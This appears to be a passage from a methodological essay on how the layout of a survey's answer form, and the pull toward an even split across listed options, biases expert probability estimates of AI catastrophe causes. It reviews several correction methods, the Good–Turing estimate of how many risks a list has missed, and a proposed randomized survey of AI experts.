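Iddir (2014), in *Mistakes to avoid*, advises engineers to break down similar events in a fault tree to the same level of detail. If an analyst stops at "pump A does not start" but traces the causes of the same failure in pump B, pump A will wrongly appear to have more influence on the final accident. The rule is much harder to apply to a cyberattack and a gradual loss of human influence than to two pumps, because nobody has agreed on which parts of those two risks are equivalent.

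Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend collecting probabilities hierarchically. An expert would first divide 100 points between misuse and loss of control, then divide the misuse points among the four kinds of misuse. Splitting misuse into more kinds could then not reduce the points given to loss of control.

However, the pull toward an even split also affects the top level of a hierarchy. Suppose an expert believes loss of control has a 10% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe, and the strength of the pull, λ, is 0.3. The expert would report 22% on a top level with two lines and 13% on a single list of five lines. The hierarchical form stops the answer from depending on how finely misuse is split, but here it also moves the answer further from what the expert believes.

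They also suggest having people rank the possibilities before giving any numbers, and asking them for ratios instead of having them distribute points. A question such as "How many times as likely is misuse as loss of control?" doesn't give people a list of categories to divide points among. These are recommendations for practice, and people may still start from a ratio of one to one when they know little.

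Asking for the total before the parts gives researchers something to compare the parts with, but it didn't keep the parts consistent with the total in Hill's experiment with search planners.

Earlier answers can also influence later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) modeled expert answers as a mixture of the expert's own belief, a pull toward an even split and a pull toward earlier answers. They applied the model to two data sets and found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page. The pull toward earlier answers persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they suggest also using a model to correct the answers.

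Researchers can also give different groups different layouts. Comparing the groups' answers shows how large the bias is and provides data to correct for it, though it doesn't make any one person's answer less biased.

### Subtracting the pull toward an even split

The correction in Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* relies on the weighted-average formula, in which every answer on a form with n lines includes the same term for the pull, λ/n. That term cancels out when an analyst subtracts one answer from another, as long as both come from forms with the same number of lines.

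Suppose someone gives 13% to "cyberattack" on a form with five lines. A second form combines cyberattack with fraud and splits a different category to keep five lines, and the person gives "cyberattack or fraud" 20%. The extra 7 points come only from fraud. Interior additivity means that fraud would add the same 7 points to any line it joined. If an analyst measures this difference for every possibility and the total is 70 points, the missing 30 points are the pull, so λ is 0.3. The person's belief about fraud is then 7/70, or 10%.

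Forms of different lengths offer a shorter route. Take the expert who gives loss of control 22% on two lines and 13% on five, and call the unknown belief q:

0.22 = λ/2 + (1 − λ)q

0.13 = λ/5 + (1 − λ)q

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.09 = 0.3λ, so λ is 0.3. The pull contributed 15 points to the first answer and 6 to the second. Removing it leaves 7 points in both cases. Dividing those 7 points by 0.7 gives 10%, the expert's belief.

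The result is sensitive to small errors. If the expert had rounded the 13% up to 15%, the corrected figure would be over 13%. Surveys would need many respondents for such errors to average out.

Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary. According to the review, the corrected beliefs in their experiment showed little or no partition dependence. The correction therefore made the answers agree across partitions, but those answers could still be wrong.

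Corrections can be checked against the true probabilities when the questions are about coin tosses. The 308 students whose answers Suleymanov reanalyzed also judged, in separate questions, the probability of each possible number of heads in ten tosses, from 0 to 10. Their average answers added up to 165%. The table shows the results of three alternative corrections to those averages. The first divides every answer by 1.65. The second removes a pull toward 1/2 from each answer, with λ set to 0.14, the value that accounts for the 165% total. The third uses Suleymanov's formula, with the exponent set to 0.70 so that the recovered beliefs add up to 100%.

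| | Correct | Students' answers | Scaled down | Even-split pull removed | Suleymanov's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 0.1% | 4.3% | 2.6% | −3.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 heads | 11.7% | 16.6% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 heads | 24.6% | 34.3% | 20.8% | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| *Errors on all 11 answers, added up* | – | 65 points | 33 points | 23 points | 20 points |

Checking the sum of the answers and scaling them down halves the total error, and the two models reduce it further. But all three methods fail on the rarest outcome, "no heads". Its estimated probability is still about 27 times too high after scaling and 12 times too high after applying Suleymanov's formula, while removing the pull toward an even split makes it negative. AI surveys often ask about events that respondents consider rare, so these methods may be least reliable for the estimates people most want to correct.

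Researchers also cannot borrow a correction from another study. Suleymanov's best single exponent was 0.69 for the students but 0.23 for adults at a food court, whose answers to the separate questions added up to 345%. Even for the same students, the best exponent ranged from 0.05 on a form with three categories to 2.17 on one with five, assuming their private beliefs matched the true probabilities. A constant pull does not fit the business school answers, because explaining both medians would require λ = 0.9 and a private belief of 150% that Wharton would win.

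Scaling answers down to sum to 100% also makes sense only when the possibilities are mutually exclusive. The categories in Saeri and colleagues' survey are not, so scaling would certainly introduce an error, even though the original answers may have been correct.

### Experts who divide the possibilities differently

All of these corrections assume that a researcher writes the list. If experts wrote their own, a security specialist might sort AI catastrophes by the weapon involved, and an economist by the institution that fails. Bordley's *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* describes a way to update a decision maker's beliefs from such experts' probabilities without requiring them to use the same list.

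Experts may be allowed to use their own lists of risks because a common list can make their answers less informative. With a common list, an economist would have to guess how a catastrophe divides among weapons, and a specialist would have to discard distinctions that matter to the estimate. But if they use separate lists, someone has to work out how the two relate, for instance how many of the specialist's cyberattacks would also count as the economist's bank failures. Each expert may also lean toward spreading probability evenly across their own list.

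*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* presents a method that accepts experts who contradict themselves and experts who judge only some of the events, as the 272 experts in the Delphi study did. The method is almost as simple as averaging and compared well with rival methods on real forecasting data. It could combine the Delphi experts' answers more consistently, but it would need their judgments of how the 24 risks overlap, which the survey did not ask for.

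Combining many experts' judgments helps less when the experts all learned from the same source. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how a decision maker should treat opinions that depend on shared information. If ten experts know AI risks mainly from one taxonomy, their agreement that unlisted dangers are negligible is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among ten independent experts.

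### Making room for unlisted dangers

Researchers can ask an open question before they show the list. Respondents then can't narrow their idea of a danger to match the printed examples, and their answers may include risks missing from the list. Researchers still need the list, though, because people overestimate how complete their own lists are, as Brems's participants did.

Asking experts for two or three unlisted dangers would be safer than asking for ten, because Ofir found that producing many causes lowers the residual category's share. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest asking for extreme or unusual scenarios and having experts work in groups, since one person may easily see what another has missed.

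Another option is to unpack the residual category. Doing so raised the category's total share in the experiment with Stanford doctors. A form about AI could replace "any other cause" with lines such as "several listed risks acting together", "slow social change" and "a technology that does not exist yet".

Researchers have to guess how many residual lines to use. Suppose an expert believes that causes outside a list of 24 deserve 30%, with λ again at 0.3. One residual line would get about 22%, and four would get about 25% in total. Reaching 30% would take about ten, and a researcher would have to know the expert's belief already to choose that number. Unpacking can also overshoot, as the search planners' answers suggest.

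Nuclear engineers, who face the same difficulty, distinguish uncertainty about a risk model's numbers and structure from "completeness uncertainty", which concerns whatever the model leaves out. If analysts deliberately leave out earthquakes, for example, they can calculate a rough upper limit for the contribution of earthquakes to the risk, or restrict the decisions that depend on the model. They can't do this for an accident that nobody has imagined, so plant designers rely on safety margins and several independent layers of protection, which may stop an accident whatever its cause. The fire at Browns Ferry showed that these layers can be less independent than they look.

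*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors start their search for hazards from the AI system rather than from a list of well-known harms. They go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), and look for hazards close to each one. For example, a model that knows chemistry and can order goods online would prompt a different search from one that can only answer questions.

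The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to wider harm to society, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

This procedure should catch some risks that a fixed list of harms would miss, but its starting points are also a taxonomy. Assessing one system at a time might miss a danger that comes from thousands of companies each adopting a system that is harmless on its own. Splitting hazards could also raise the combined figure. If the lowest band assessors can assign is one in a million, dividing one negligible hazard into ten raises its total to ten in a million.

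Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee complete safety, and they recommend leaving an ample buffer for unknown risks. They also note that an AI system, unlike a power station, can discover ways to fail that its designers did not foresee. A list of possible failures that was complete on the day of the assessment could therefore become incomplete even if nobody changed the system's surroundings.

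### Estimating how much a list has missed

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of what they have not seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this from their wartime codebreaking. If N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of categories observed exactly once, then

chance that the next observation belongs to a new category ≈ N₁/N.

If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%. This is because any of the 100 could have been caught last, and 12 of them would then have been a new species.

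The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same population. Risks listed in AI risk taxonomies do not meet this assumption, because people who write taxonomies read each other's work. If a second team copied an entire collection of risks, every risk would appear at least twice. N₁, the number of risks that appear exactly once, would fall to zero, and the formula would imply that no risks were missing, even though nobody had looked for new ones.

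Overlapping categories also cause the opposite error. If one author calls a danger "power-seeking" and another calls it "loss of control", a researcher who counts these as separate risks will make the list look less complete than it is.

The estimate of missing subdomains also depends on granularity. Only 3% of the 74 frameworks in the MIT repository, or about two, mention AI welfare. If no other subdomain appears in just one framework, the estimate is zero. Sorting the same 1,725 risks into hundreds of narrow categories would leave many categories with a single entry and produce a much higher estimate.

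The method would suit AI incidents better if researchers sampled them at random and sorted them by fixed rules. It could then estimate the chance that the next incident is of a new kind. This estimate would not measure danger, because a new kind of incident could be a trivial malfunction or a catastrophe.

### A survey that would test AI experts

A randomized survey could directly measure the effect of splitting AI risks. Two groups of experts would first read the same short descriptions of eight dangers, so that they had the same content in mind. They would then assume that AI had caused a catastrophe with at least a million deaths by 2036, and divide 100 points among its possible main causes. The groups would differ only in how the answer form split those causes into lines.

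| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattack, biological attack, chemical attack, autonomous weapons | four lines | one line that names all four |
| Loss of control: sudden takeover, gradual handover of institutions, collusion among AI systems, a military system nobody can switch off | one line that names all four | four lines |
| Any other cause | one line | one line |
| *Misuse under an even split* | *67%* | *17%* |

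Both forms have six lines, so form length cannot explain a difference between the two groups' estimates. Under the weighted-average formula, their estimates for misuse would differ by 50λ points, which is 15 points if λ is 0.3 and 5 points if it is 0.1.

If individual answers typically fall about 25 points from the average, a survey would need about 45 experts per form for an 80% chance of detecting the larger gap, and about 400 per form for the smaller one. AI Impacts reached enough researchers to detect either gap, but the Delphi study had enough experts to detect only the larger one.

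Every expert would also state the total probability of such a catastrophe, half before seeing the list and half after. A difference between the two groups' totals would show that working through a list changes the overall estimate. Multiplying an expert's total by the share they gave each cause would give the probability of a catastrophe from that cause, which is the figure a funder needs.

A third group could rate each line of Form A separately, without having to make the ratings add up to 100. If their totals averaged more than 100, that would be a real inconsistency.

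To reveal unclear labels, the survey should end by asking respondents to sort a dozen short scenarios under the headings, much as people sorted causes in Russo and Kolzow's experiment. If many put an AI agent that launches a cyberattack on its own under "misuse", part of the gap could come from the labels.

Researchers could add a question with a checkable answer. For example, experts might forecast what share of the incidents added to a public database over the next six months will involve misuse, again with misuse listed as either four categories or one. Researchers could then check which layout produced forecasts closer to the actual share, and whether removing the layout's estimated effect improved the forecasts.

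A gap near zero among 800 experts would be good evidence that AI specialists are not strongly drawn to an even split when they divide points. If the gap were 15 points, whoever drafts the form could raise the experts' estimate of misuse from less than half of the risk to more than half without giving them any new information.
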